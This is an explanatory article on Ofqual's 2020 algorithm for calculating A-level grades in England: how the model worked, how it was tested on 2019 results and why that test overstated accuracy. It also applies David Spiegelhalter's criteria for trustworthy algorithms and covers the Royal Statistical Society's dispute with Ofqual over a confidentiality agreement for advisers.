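# David Spiegelhalter on the 2020 Ofqual exam-grading algorithm

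## How England's 2020 A-level grades were calculated and tested

Sir David Spiegelhalter is a British statistician at the University of Cambridge and a former president of the Royal Statistical Society. He commented publicly on the grades that Ofqual, England's qualifications and exams regulator, awarded by algorithm in August 2020. A statistician's view mattered because much of the dispute was about how well past results predict particular students' grades and what would count as a fair test of those predictions.

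A levels are the exams that students in England usually take at 18, and universities make many of their offers conditional on the results. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail.

### From cancelled exams to withdrawn grades

On 18 March 2020, as coronavirus spread, the government cancelled that summer's exams. On 31 March the education secretary sent Ofqual a formal direction to replace them with calculated results. Williamson (2020), in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, said these should draw on schools' judgements of their students along with other evidence. Ofqual was to standardise the results across schools and ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Students were to be able to appeal if the process had used the wrong data or gone wrong, but not to challenge a teacher's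 judgement, and anyone unhappy with a grade should have the chance to sit an exam later. Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that it would have due regard to the direction, and opened a consultation on how to standardise the results.

Schools and colleges, which the exam system calls centres, sent in two judgements on each student in each subject. The centre assessment grade was the grade the student would most likely have achieved if the exam had taken place. The rank order listed the centre's students in the subject from strongest to weakest, with no ties.

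Simply awarding the centre assessment grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or better from 51.1% to 64.9%, according to Ofqual's interim report of August 2020, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. By comparison, the share at A or better had moved by one point between 2018 and 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how a student would do on a good day. Centres also differed in how generous they were, so equally able students could have ended up with different grades depending on where they studied.

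Results came out on 13 August. Of 718,276 A-level grades in England, 39.1% were lower than the centre assessment grade, 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher. Most reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. That day, Williamson wrote to Ofqual, describing the standardisation as in line with his March direction (Department for Education, *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*).

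The calculated grades lasted four days. The decision to award centre assessment grades instead came on 17 August, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Students whose calculated grade was higher kept it, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains. In *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*, Stacey (2020), then Ofqual's acting chief regulator, put the resulting rise in A and A* grades at 13 percentage points, the sort of rise Williamson had asked Ofqual to prevent. Ofqual's chair later told MPs that neither appeals nor autumn exams could make up for the unfairness students felt when, without having sat the exam, they received a grade that they and their teachers did not recognise.

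### The Direct Centre Performance model

The simplest remedy for generous grading would have been to lower every centre's grades by the same amount. Ofqual rejected this because it would have preserved generous centres' advantage and penalised cautious ones. Students' own earlier exam results were too weak a basis for predicting their individual grades. At A level, earlier results correlate with final ones at between 0.57 and 0.71, so they account for roughly a third to a half of the variation. Ofqual also thought that predicting grades this way came close to profiling. It decided instead to predict a set of grades for each centre in each subject, and to use the teachers' rank order to determine which student received each grade.

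The version Ofqual chose, the Direct Centre Performance model, starts from the centre's past results. For A levels, the exam boards pooled the centre's results in the subject from 2017 to 2019 and calculated $c_k$, the share of students who had reached grade $k$ or better.

They then adjusted for the strength of the new students. Using national data, the boards sorted past students into ten bands by their average score at GCSE (the exams students take at 16) and counted how many in each band got each A-level grade. In Ofqual's illustration, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 0.5% of the fifth band. Applying these national rates to the centre's past students gives a predicted share $p_k$, and applying them to its 2020 students gives $q_k$. The difference between the two is how much better or worse the new group should do, going by GCSEs alone. A centre that regularly beats the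 national pattern keeps its advantage, because $c_k$ already includes it.

Not every student has a GCSE record that the boards could match. So they multiplied the adjustment by $r$, the proportion of students with a matched record, using either the past figure or the 2020 figure, whichever was lower. The prediction for the centre is then:

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

With no matched students at all, $r$ is zero and the centre's history carries over unchanged.

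Next the boards assigned grades in rank order, starting with the top grade and matching the predicted shares as closely as whole numbers of students allowed. In a class of ordinary size, they used only the ranking and ignored the centre assessment grades, so a teacher's certainty that the best student deserved an A* made no difference.

The last step was a national correction. The boards gave each student a notional mark, with each grade spanning 100 marks, based on where the student ranked within the centre's predicted share for that grade. They then pooled the marks across the country and moved the grade boundaries until results in the subject matched a national prediction. Students close to a boundary were the first to change grade.

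Small classes had a different rule, because a handful of past students says little about the next handful. Ofqual measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 and the number in the historical data:

$$H = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{2020}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1}$$

If $H$ was below 5, the boards used the centre assessment grades unchanged. If it was above 15, they used only the statistical prediction. In between, they blended the two, giving the centre assessment grades a weight of $(15-H)/10$. For example, a class of eight with 24 predecessors had an $H$ of 12, so its centre assessment grades counted for 30%. A centre with no history in the subject had an $H$ of zero, whatever its class size. Based on 2019 entries, roughly four in five A-level results would have come from centres with an $H$ above 15.

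Since the teachers' grades were mostly optimistic, this rule was bound to favour small classes. Ofqual could have lowered everyone else's results to hold the national total steady, but decided against it on the ground that students in larger classes would then have received lower grades because of other people's leniency. The effect varied by subject. In German and music, where about 70% of centres fell under the lower threshold, the share of grades at A or better rose by 13.3 and 16.5 percentage points from 2019. In mathematics, where 9% of centres did, it rose by 0.8 points. The increase also varied by type of school. Independent (fee-paying) schools gained 4.7 points at A or better, while sixth-form and further education colleges gained 0.3. Ofqual pointed out that such changes differ between types of centre in any year, and its figures do not separate class size from other causes, but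 the rule would produce a gap in that direction if independent schools had more of the small classes.

### An invented class of 20

The following made-up class shows the arithmetic. It has 20 students in 2020 and had 60 over the previous three years, none of whom got an A*, so $H$ is 30, well above the upper threshold. GCSE records exist for 18 of the 2020 students and 57 of the earlier ones, so $r$ is 0.9. Every row except the last gives the percentage of students at that grade or better.

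| | A* | A | B | C | D | E | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past results ($c$) | 0 | 5 | 25 | 60 | 85 | 95 | 100 |
| National rates, past students ($p$) | 2 | 10 | 30 | 62 | 86 | 96 | 100 |
| National rates, 2020 students ($q$) | 3 | 14 | 36 | 68 | 89 | 97 | 100 |
| Prediction ($P$) | 0.9 | 8.6 | 30.4 | 65.4 | 87.7 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Students given this grade | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

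The new group is slightly stronger than earlier groups, so the predicted share of A* grades rises to 0.9%. In a group of 20, that is less than one fifth of a student, so nobody gets an A*.

If the top-ranked student has GCSEs in the top national band, those results still enter the calculation only through the class as a whole. A 36.1% chance of an A*, spread over 18 matched students, adds two percentage points to $q$ and, after scaling, 1.8 points to the prediction. In a class of 20, the prediction must reach 2.5% before rounding yields one A*. The student therefore cannot earn the grade without stronger classmates or A*s among students in earlier years, unless the national correction lowers the boundary enough. This student's notional mark is 579 and the A* boundary starts at 600, so the boundary would have to fall by 21 marks across the whole country.

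The lowest-ranked students face the opposite problem. Three of the 60 earlier students failed, so someone fails in 2020, even if the teachers thought everyone would pass.

### The test on 2019 results

Because students did not sit exams in 2020, Ofqual tested 11 methods on 2019. It used each method to predict that year's grades using only data from earlier years, then compared the predictions with the real grades. Three of the methods were variants of the Direct Centre Performance model, and eight were regression models that predicted marks or grades from students' earlier results.

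Ofqual chose the standard version of its method, although a modified version, which put less weight on a centre's past results when it had few past students, was more accurate in all eight subjects of the main comparison (four A levels and four GCSEs), by at most 1.7 points. Ofqual preferred the standard version because its errors depended less on the social and ethnic make-up of a centre. The regressions were less practical because some failed to converge on a solution and four exam boards had to run the same method, on time, for up to 157 qualifications.

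For the chosen model, the results at A level included these:

| Subject | Students in 2019 | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 63,580 | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| French | 7,589 | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| German | 2,857 | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% |

Of the 55 subjects, the model was most accurate in history and least accurate in Italian. Its average accuracy, weighted by the number of students in each subject, was about 61%, so it got roughly four grades in ten wrong. In mathematics alone, that is about 33,000 students. Ofqual gave more prominence to accuracy within one grade, though one grade often decides whether a student meets a university offer. Accuracy within one grade exceeded 90% in 51 subjects when centres with fewer than ten students in the subject were excluded. With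 every centre included, it exceeded 90% in 41 subjects, according to figures in the report's annex.

Even these figures overstate the method's accuracy. The test needed a rank order for every class, and no teacher had supplied one in 2019, so Ofqual ranked the students by their actual marks in the 2019 exams. The only limitation it mentioned at that point was that some students would tie. But this ranking already contains much of what the model was meant to predict. If the predicted set of grades for a centre is right, ranking by exam marks guarantees that every student there gets the right grade.

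In 2020 teachers had to rank students without exam results. Even if the invented class would have earned exactly two As, four Bs and so on, a teacher might swap the students who would have come second and third. One would then get an A instead of a B, and the other a B instead of an A, reducing accuracy from 100% to 90%. A ranking mistake can occasionally correct a wrong grade by luck, but it usually adds errors. Ofqual acknowledged the condition in its summary of the tests, describing accuracy as comparable with a typical year "when assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct". It had research suggesting that teachers rank students better than they predict grades, but no measurement of how well they would rank the 2020 students, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

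Ofqual tested the model without its small-class rule because it had no comparable centre assessment grades for 2019. The test therefore probably understated accuracy in subjects like Italian, where the tested version was least accurate.

### Ignored uncertainty

Guy Nason, a statistician at Imperial College London whom the RSS had offered to Ofqual as an adviser, and George Constantinides, an engineering professor at the same university, objected that the method ignored uncertainty. The invented class of 20 gives an idea of how large that uncertainty was. The method turned a prediction of 8.6% at A or better into exactly two students. If 8.6% was right and each student had that chance, which is a crude assumption, the class would get exactly two such grades in only about 28% of years, none in about 17%, and four or more in about 9%.

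The problem is worse for the A*. If each of 20 students has a 0.9% chance of an A*, about one such class in six would produce at least one, but the calculation awards none in any such class. The national correction can restore the missing A*s to the total, but they go to the students with the highest notional marks, which depend on class size and the centre's history as well as on the student.

Real results also vary more from year to year than the predicted ones. Ofqual found that centres' actual results in GCSE English language changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model predicted. A school heading for an unusually good year would have received grades close to its average.

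Ofqual had considered a formula that took more account of this, which it credited to the researcher Tim Benton. The formula would have given the teachers' grades some weight in every class, shrinking as the numbers grew. The weight was $6/(H+6)$, or one-sixth for the invented class, where Ofqual's rule gave them none. Ofqual turned it down because the results of even fairly large centres would still have depended partly on how generous their teachers had been, which is a real drawback. The formula would also not have helped the outstanding student, because if the teachers had put forward a single A*, the blended share would have been 1.6%, still short of 2.5%.

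Any method that issues one grade per student must round somewhere, so the objection does not by itself lead to better grades. It is more relevant to how much to trust a single calculated grade. In the 2019 test, with students ranked perfectly, a typical A-level student's calculated grade had about a 61% chance of being right.

Ofqual replied, correctly, that ordinary exam grades are imprecise too. Two examiners can mark the same essay differently, and a few marks can move a student across a grade boundary. Ofqual measures this imprecision by the probability that a student receives the "definitive" grade, the one the senior examiner's marking would have produced. When it compared the model's accuracy with those probabilities for similar subjects, the two ranges looked alike.

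This argument has some merit. If the exam grade is itself partly noise, no forecast could match it every time, and 100% accuracy is the wrong standard. But the comparison favours the model, because the 2019 rankings came from the same marks as the 2019 grades. They contained the same marking errors, which raised the model's measured accuracy. Teachers' rankings in 2020 were not based on exam marks, so the model no longer had this advantage. Students who doubt an ordinary grade can also ask for a review of the marking, but in 2020 most had no exam script to review, and the appeals that Williamson had asked for covered only the data and the process.

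## What Spiegelhalter said, and how he judges an algorithm

No dated remark by Spiegelhalter on Ofqual's algorithm, or on the RSS's offer of expert help, has been found, so it is unconfirmed whether he commented publicly on the grades. He wrote and broadcast often during the pandemic, and a remark may exist in his *Observer* column, in radio interviews, or in his books *Covid by Numbers* (2021) and *The Art of Uncertainty* (2024). Before the grading controversy, he had explained in some detail how he thinks people should judge algorithms. Those standards can be applied to Ofqual's algorithm, but the resulting verdicts should not be attributed to him.

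### His posts, and what he said in 2020

The RSS's statements on the grades are not his either. He was its president in 2017–18, as *David Spiegelhalter's Personal Home Page* records, but by 2020 the president was Deborah Ashby. She and a vice-president, Sharon Witherspoon, wrote to the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) on 14 August asking for a review. *Review of statistical models used for grading 2020 exam results* (Humpherson, 2020) is the regulator's reply to them both. Spiegelhalter was joint chair of the RSS's Covid-19 task force that autumn, and he had joined the board of the UK Statistics Authority in 2020 as a non-executive director. The OSR is the Authority's regulatory arm, but his seat on the board does not show that he took part in the review.

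His most relevant traced remarks from those months come from a panel discussion after Ashby's Florence Nightingale lecture, which the University of Oxford's *Professor Deborah Ashby* page dates to 1 December 2020. In the recording, which the University of Oxford (2021) published in February, he talked about Covid data and never mentioned exams. He declared his seat at the Authority before praising official statisticians. He criticised "fishbowl transparency", his term for publishing a huge PDF that nobody can do much with. He said of the Covid restrictions that people should "know exactly why these decisions are being made about us".

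Students could have asked for the same in August, but he did not draw the comparison. He also told the panel that he tried never to say what policy should be, only what the evidence was and how it could be better. His standards therefore apply to how far anyone should have believed a calculated grade, not to whether ministers were right to abandon the grades.

### Trustworthiness and intelligent transparency

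Much of his approach comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), the slides of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Spiegelhalter took up her advice that organisations should stop trying to increase trust and should demonstrate trustworthiness instead. An organisation can win trust just by sounding sure of itself, without giving people the good grounds for belief that trustworthiness requires.

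He then separated claims about an algorithm from claims made by it. Ofqual's description of its model's accuracy as comparable with a typical year was a claim about the algorithm, and a student's B in history was a claim made by it. Ofqual's description could be honest even if the B was wrong for that student. Spiegelhalter used the same distinction in *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review* dated 31 January 2020, less than two months before the government cancelled the exams. The article is about health care and criminal justice, and one of the article's examples, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Should we trust algorithms*, is HART, a British tool for assessing the risk that someone will reoffend.

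O'Neill's other idea is intelligent transparency, which requires that people can find the information disclosed, understand it, use it and assess whether it is right. Spiegelhalter's slides show how disclosure can fall short of this, using two decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions, for predicting who survived the *Titanic*. The simple tree asks a handful of questions and is easy to follow. The other asks roughly a dozen, half of them about the ticket price. Although every branch is visible, it is hard to see why the tree gives the answer it does.

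He turned these ideas into a list of five requirements for a 2018 talk at the Alan Turing Institute. According to the abstract, CCIMI's *Turing Lecture*, people should ideally be able to check an algorithm's basis, its past performance, the reasoning behind its current claim and the uncertainty around that claim. The explanations should also suit different levels of expertise.

His example of good practice is Predict, a website that helps women and their doctors choose further treatment after breast cancer surgery. It estimates a woman's chances of survival for up to 15 years and shows how each treatment would change them. It is based on a regression analysis of 3,700 women, which its developers validated on three independent data sets. The estimate updates immediately when a user changes a detail. The slides list five levels of explanation (the Turing abstract has four): a short verbal summary,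 graphs and numbers, text and tables on the methods, the mathematics, and the computer code. About 30,000 people a month were using Predict in 2018.

Predict gives advice that the woman and her doctor can weigh against everything else they know, whereas Ofqual's calculation produced the grade itself. That seems a reason to hold Ofqual's calculation to a higher standard, although Spiegelhalter's list doesn't make this distinction.

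### Testing in phases

A new drug goes through four phases of testing, and *Should We Trust Algorithms?* proposes a parallel structure for algorithms. The 2018 slides give the details:

| Phase | Drugs | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety in the first human subjects | Performance on test cases |
| 2 | Likely benefit and best use in selected patients | Comparison with human judgement, and tests with users |
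| 3 | Randomised trials against existing treatment | Controlled trials of the effect in real use |
| 4 | Monitoring for long-term side effects | Monitoring for problems in routine use |

The *Titanic* trees belong to phase 1. Spiegelhalter used 70% of the records of 1,309 passengers to build several algorithms and kept the other 30% for testing. The simple tree correctly classified 80.6% of the test passengers. That seems less impressive compared with the 63.9% achieved by giving everyone the same 39% chance of surviving, which amounts to predicting that everyone died.

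The complicated tree was also right 80.6% of the time. To separate the two, he used the Brier score, which measures how good the stated probabilities are:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to an event, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance adds 0.01 to the sum if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so a confident mistake raises the score a lot. The simple tree scored 0.139 and the complicated one 0.150. But when he redrew the test sample thousands of times, the simple tree had only a 63% probability of being the best of the algorithms he compared.

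Ofqual's trial run on 2019 results was also a phase 1 test. Its model gave each student a grade without a probability, so nobody could check whether, for example, grades with a 70% probability were correct 70% of the time.

Later phases can reverse the conclusion drawn from the first. Spiegelhalter gives the example of a 29-month trial of a computer system for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. The researchers randomly assigned 40 junior doctors in emergency departments to work as usual, to fill in structured forms, or to use the forms with the computer, in some cases with feedback on their performance. The system was clumsy and only 64% accurate. When it diagnosed appendicitis, it was wrong more than half the time, and it hardly ever corrected a doctor's mistake. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, admissions and surgery fell by more than 45%. Spiegelhalter's explanation is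 that the forms and the computer encouraged junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis, and more of them correctly recognised the harmless cases.

Ofqual's model had an accuracy of about 61% on a much easier test. The trial is a reason not to condemn or approve an algorithm on a figure like that alone. An algorithm should be judged by what happens when people use it, and Ofqual had no evidence of that. For phase 2 it would have needed rankings that teachers had made without knowing the exam results. Phase 3 was impossible because results day was less than five months after the cancellation and nobody would have agreed to randomise students' grades. So the model went straight from test cases to national use. The emergency excuses much of this, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger, and a body in that position has even more reason to be frank about what it hasn't tested.

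### The five checks applied to Ofqual's algorithm

Ofqual did reasonably well on the first check, the algorithm's basis, but did so late. *Short Cuts* in the London Review of Books found the report Ofqual published on results day long but mostly accessible. Outsiders could work out from it what the model used and what it left out, and they soon found faults. An article in Significance, a statistics magazine, pointed out that a three-year average ignores whether a school is improving or declining. If the share of students at A or better had risen from 10% to 20% to 30% in classes of equal size, the calculation used 20% as the school's history.

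Constantinides said in the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the Ofqual interim report* that he thought the adjustment for students' earlier results would disadvantage centres that "do well in narrowing gaps". This could happen because the adjustment relied on national rates. A college might be unusually good at helping students with weak GCSEs catch up. If its 2020 students had weaker GCSEs than their predecessors, the model would have lowered its grades by the national amount, even though the college's own record suggested a smaller drop.

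Ofqual published plenty of figures on the algorithm's past performance, but they came from a test that ranked students by their actual exam marks. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) had warned on 6 August that teachers' rankings were uncertain, especially for students in the middle, and said that statisticians had ways of allowing for this. Ofqual did state its assumption about the rankings, which counts in its favour, but Spiegelhalter thinks assumptions deserve more attention than a line in a summary. In an interview that seems to date from autumn 2020, Idries Shah Foundation's *Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, he said that "getting your assumptions wrong is making a statistical mistake", even if every calculation is correct. His examples were Covid tests and the financial models that failed in 2008. By that standard, Ofqual should also have published figures showing how accurate the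 algorithm was when teachers' rankings were imperfect. It could have produced them by shuffling some of the 2019 rankings and running the test again.

It was easier to explain how a particular grade was reached than to defend the reasoning. In his slides, Spiegelhalter suggests asking what tipped the balance and what would have happened if the inputs had been different. He once did this by hand for Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, which had narrowly missed a third star in an official rating. If four more of its 417 junior doctors had complied with rules on working hours, a percentage would have rounded up, raising a chain of scores and giving the hospital its third star.

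The same exercise works for the top student in the invented class of 20, who missed an A* largely because nobody at the centre had got one in the previous three years. That explains the grade, but it includes hardly anything the student could have changed.

Spiegelhalter had seen how people react when an algorithm ignores something they think should count. He and his colleagues had adapted an existing model to make a calculator that tells people their "heart age", based on their risk of disease. The idea could do good: in a randomised trial with more than 3,000 people, those shown their heart age had reduced their risk more after a year than those given an ordinary risk score. But the calculator had 2.9 million users in three days, and many were furious. People who kept fit thought it unfair that it ignored exercise, which the medical records behind it did not cover. His team planned to add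 exercise to the calculation. Ofqual had no such remedy, because its model left out the student's own performance in the exam.

The model did worst on uncertainty. The Education Policy Institute (2020) asked whether giving each student a band of likely grades, instead of a single grade, might have eased the controversy. FE Week's *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash* reported the OSR's later finding that the limitations and uncertainty had not been fully communicated. Spiegelhalter's slides cite research by his own group suggesting that organisations can admit doubt without the loss of credibility they often fear, provided they are confident and clear about what they don't know. A band would still have been awkward for universities, since an admissions tutor can't tell from "B or C" whether a student has met an offer of a B, but it might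 have persuaded some tutors to be lenient about near misses.

The remaining criterion is explanations for different readers. Experts got a full technical report only once the grades were out. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, Ofqual held back the precise model until results day on the principle that everyone should get their results at the same time. This reasoning has some merit, because a school that knew the formula could have worked out roughly what many of its students would get. The institute presumed that Ofqual had stayed silent earlier to stop teachers tailoring their grades to the model. Both reasons count against publishing the model early, but not against letting independent experts examine it in private, which would have met at least part of O'Neill's demand that information be open to assessment.

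### His more recent views

Spiegelhalter has since become more insistent about the limits of models. In *The Art Of Uncertainty*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Evolving Leader, he said that every calculated margin of error depends on the model's assumptions being true, and they never quite are. He now recommends that analysts start by saying how confident they are in their own analysis, as the scientists advising the government on Covid did on a scale from low to high. He calls caveats at the bottom of a report "completely inadequate". On such a scale, Ofqual might have claimed high confidence in the national totals, which it had fixed in advance, and much less in any one student's grade. He also went further than in 2018 on trust, saying that sceptics trust a source more when it gives a balanced account and admits uncertainty.

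In the same interview, he recommended red teams, groups whose job is to attack an organisation's assumptions. He praised Barack Obama for setting several independent teams to judge how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30–40% to 80–90%, and Spiegelhalter thought it right that Obama saw the whole range before deciding. Ofqual could have done something similar by comparing the grades each student got from the 11 methods it tried out, taking some reassurance if most of them agreed and treating disagreement as a warning. But the methods shared much of the same data, so they could all have been wrong together. Outsiders, such as the two the RSS had offered Ofqual, would have been better placed to notice.

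## The Royal Statistical Society's offer and the confidentiality agreement

The two outsiders were Guy Nason and Paula Williamson, a professor of medical statistics at the University of Liverpool. According to Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*, Sharon Witherspoon proposed them in a letter offering Ofqual the RSS's help. Neither advised on the grades, because the RSS and Ofqual never agreed on what an adviser would have to keep secret.

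### From the offer to Ofqual's reply

The RSS sent this letter on 9 April 2020, though accounts of the affair variously put it in March, April or May. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) gave the 9 April date two months later, in written evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee. This is consistent with the RSS's *RSS alerts Ofqual to stats issues relating to 2020 exam grading* (2020), a news item of 6 May that dates Witherspoon's letter to "last month". The confusion about May comes from the RSS's own website, where *RSS statement on grade adjustment in UK exams in 2020* (2020) gives May as the month of the offer, perhaps because the RSS sent Ofqual an important email about confidentiality on 13 May.

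Witherspoon asked Ofqual to work with an expert advisory group, which she thought "preferable to a purely internal process". Ofqual later said it already had one, which first met in early April, but it had not announced the group when she wrote. The RSS's objection that the group had too few independent members must therefore have come later. Even then, in its June evidence, the RSS called the members it knew "serious and knowledgeable".

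Ofqual eventually told the RSS that it could consider the two statisticians if they signed a confidentiality agreement. In its email of 13 May, the RSS objected to the terms. It asked whether Ofqual would minute the discussions and whether people could obtain the minutes under freedom of information law, so that any dissent would be on the public record. It also asked whether the two statisticians would be members of the advisory group. The RSS said it was still willing to help if Ofqual could offer a more suitable agreement.

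Ofqual's board met that day. According to Ofqual's *Minutes Emergency Board Meeting* (2020), the board decided to consult the exam boards, but not the public, on the final details of the model. It left the final decisions to Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's director of research, in discussion with the chair of the advisory group. Some important choices were still open, including how to define a small centre. A board member asked whether the weight given to the statistics could increase gradually with a centre's size, as it eventually did.

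The RSS held back its evidence to the Education Committee while it waited for an answer. It submitted the evidence on 8 June, after taking out a passage about the confidentiality agreement to keep the tone constructive. It told MPs that an expert group that included statisticians could reduce the risk of a serious outside challenge to the method. Failing that, it suggested a review by the Office for National Statistics or the OSR. The committee cited this evidence in its July report and asked Ofqual to publish the model early enough for people to scrutinise it.

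Ofqual replied on 3 July, 51 days after the RSS's email. By then, teachers had submitted their grades and rankings. The RSS asked for different terms and didn't get them. It did not sign the agreement, and the offer lapsed. Civil Service World reported, less accurately, that the statisticians had refused to sign.

### What two outsiders could have added

Meadows told MPs in September that the advisory group had ten members, only one of whom worked for an organisation associated with the exam boards (House of Commons Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). The others included independent consultants and people from Ofsted (the schools inspectorate), UCAS (the university admissions service) and the University of Oxford. One member also sat on the RSS's education policy group.

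The RSS had a stricter idea of independence. It wanted more members who were neither government employees nor current or former employees of the regulators, and it had picked its two statisticians partly because they had no ties to exam boards either. Meadows's count was based only on where members worked at the time. Booth's *Ofqual disbands standards committee* mentions that the group's chair, Mike Cresswell, sat on Ofqual's board and had been chief executive of the exam board AQA. That experience is useful for designing a grading system, but it also means he wasn't an outsider.

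The group advised on the model, which Ofqual built with about 20 technical experts from the exam boards. Meadows told MPs that exam board officers had signed off the final requirements without raising concerns. Cambridge Assessment, whose staff had worked on the model, told the committee that nobody had asked it to review the final version. Neither account describes a check by people who had no part in the work.

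Outsiders could have made the most difference early on, when Ofqual was still deciding what to ask teachers for. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) suggested asking them how certain they were about each prediction, or estimating the uncertainty from a sample of centres. In a class of 20, a teacher might have been sure of the top two students but unable to separate the next eight. The rank order hid this because it allowed no ties. *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020), issued a week before results day, added that Ofqual could have collected each student's coursework and mock exam results, which might have allowed it to adjust grades individually. This would all have meant extra work for teachers while schools were closed, and Ofqual might reasonably have said no.

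Two more statisticians could not have brought back the exams or overruled the education secretary on grade inflation. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs that it was "exactly the wrong conclusion" to think a better algorithm would have made the grades fair, because the available information was too weak to predict individual results accurately enough. He was probably right that no algorithm could have satisfied students. But Ofqual also had to decide what to claim about its model, and outsiders could have helped with that even late in the process, for instance by insisting that Ofqual test the model with imperfect rankings.

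### What the agreement covered

Ofqual's *Non Disclosure Agreement* (2020) is a short form with a blank for the name of the adviser's organisation. It is dated 31 March, nine days before Witherspoon's letter, so Ofqual evidently didn't write it with the RSS in mind.

The agreement defines confidential information very broadly, to include business, strategic, technical and operational information "of whatever kind", spoken or written, that relates to Ofqual and is supplied by Ofqual for the work on the 2020 grades. An adviser had to keep it in strict confidence and could not use it for any other purpose without Ofqual's written consent.

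The agreement made five exceptions. Information did not count as confidential if it became public through no fault of the adviser, or if the adviser got it from someone free to share it, already knew it independently, worked it out without Ofqual's information, or had to disclose it by law.

These obligations lasted five years from the date of the agreement, which on the published form means until 31 March 2025. A separate clause barred advisers from announcing their involvement without Ofqual's written agreement. The form does not specifically ban or explicitly permit commenting on the model.

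### Two readings

The Royal Statistical Society (2020) raised the agreement in a letter to the OSR on 14 August, the day after A-level results came out. It wrote that it understood the agreement to bar the two statisticians, for several years, from "commenting in any way" on Ofqual's choice of model.

Taylor replied on 21 August that this was incorrect. In his letter, which Ofqual published with the agreement (Ofqual, 2020), he wrote that members were barred only from disclosing "confidential information shared within the group". Once Ofqual had published the model on results day, he said, they could comment on it without restriction. He called the arrangement normal and entirely ethical. He also complained that the RSS had caused widespread suspicion of Ofqual and cast doubt on the reputations of the advisers who took part.

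In its answer of 24 August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) accepted that signatories could have commented on whatever Ofqual chose to publish. This was a concession, since "in any way" had suggested otherwise. But the RSS said its point had been about the *choice* of the model, including how Ofqual was commissioned to do the work and how it settled the trade-offs. For example, it said the agreement would have barred comment on who set the limit on grade inflation, how they set it and whether it was appropriate.

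That example is weaker than it looks. The limit came from education secretary Williamson's *Direction issued to the Chief Regulator of Ofqual* (2020), which the government published on 3 April, so anyone could discuss who had set it and whether it was sensible. Ofqual's results-day report also explained which other models it had considered, how they had performed and why it had preferred this one. But how officials and ministers had reached their decisions remained private, and an adviser who learned something about it in a meeting could not have repeated it. Taylor later told MPs that Ofqual and the Department for Education had been in "continuous collaboration" over the design.

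The wording seems to lead to the following results, although a court might have read it more narrowly.

| What an adviser might have wanted to say in late August 2020 | Allowed without Ofqual's consent? |
|---|---|
| The published rule for small classes gives them an unfair advantage | Yes, because the rule was public |
| The education secretary should have accepted more grade inflation | Yes, because his direction was public |
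| Ofqual ran a test that went badly and left it out of its report | No |
| I advised Ofqual and argued against this model | Probably not |
| Ofqual chose the wrong model (from someone who has seen unpublished tests) | Unclear |

The fourth case is difficult because Ofqual had not supplied the advisers' own arguments, so the definition may not cover them. But advisers who mentioned their arguments would also reveal that they had been involved. Ofqual could hardly have objected to someone confirming their membership if it had already named them as a member, but the clause still requires written consent and makes no exception for facts that are already public.

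In the last case, the opinion reveals no confidential information. But the agreement also restricted how advisers used such information, and using it to form a public criticism was arguably not part of the advisory work, so a cautious adviser might well have kept quiet.

So Taylor was right about the published model, and the RSS's first description of the agreement was too sweeping. But Taylor also went too far when he wrote that members could make general comments about the process, without mentioning the clause on announcing their involvement. Ofqual may have been relaxed about this in practice. By early September David Blow, a member of the advisory group, had publicly called on the government to let centres resubmit their grades. But he was commenting on what should happen next, which doesn't show how Ofqual would have reacted if a member had criticised the way it chose the model.

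Stian Westlake, the RSS's chief executive, made a better argument than the one about grade inflation. According to Tes, an education magazine, he pointed out that when Ofqual asked the statisticians to sign the confidentiality agreement, they could not have known what it would later publish. Ofqual published a great deal, but if it had published only a two-page summary, the agreement would have left its advisers with very little they could discuss.

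### Had Ofqual replied?

The RSS and Taylor also disagreed about whether the society had received a response to its questions about the agreement. On 14 August the RSS wrote that it "did not get an official response". Taylor pointed to the email of 3 July, which he said gave assurances about the agreement's purpose. The RSS replied that the assurances were only general and that the email had not addressed the terms, the minutes or its other specific concerns.

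Going by the email as the RSS quoted it, Ofqual wanted to consult the two statisticians one to one and had apparently not meant them to join the advisory group. It needed the agreement "merely to enable us to speak freely and openly" and to share sensitive information. After almost three months, the two sides still had different roles in mind for the statisticians.

The RSS's August letter gave the misleading impression that Ofqual had never replied. Westlake's phrase on BBC radio, "a partial response to our questions after 51 days", was fairer. Taylor, however, cited the reply without mentioning how long it had taken or what it left out. The RSS offered to publish the whole correspondence if any question of fact remained.

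### Secrecy before and after results day

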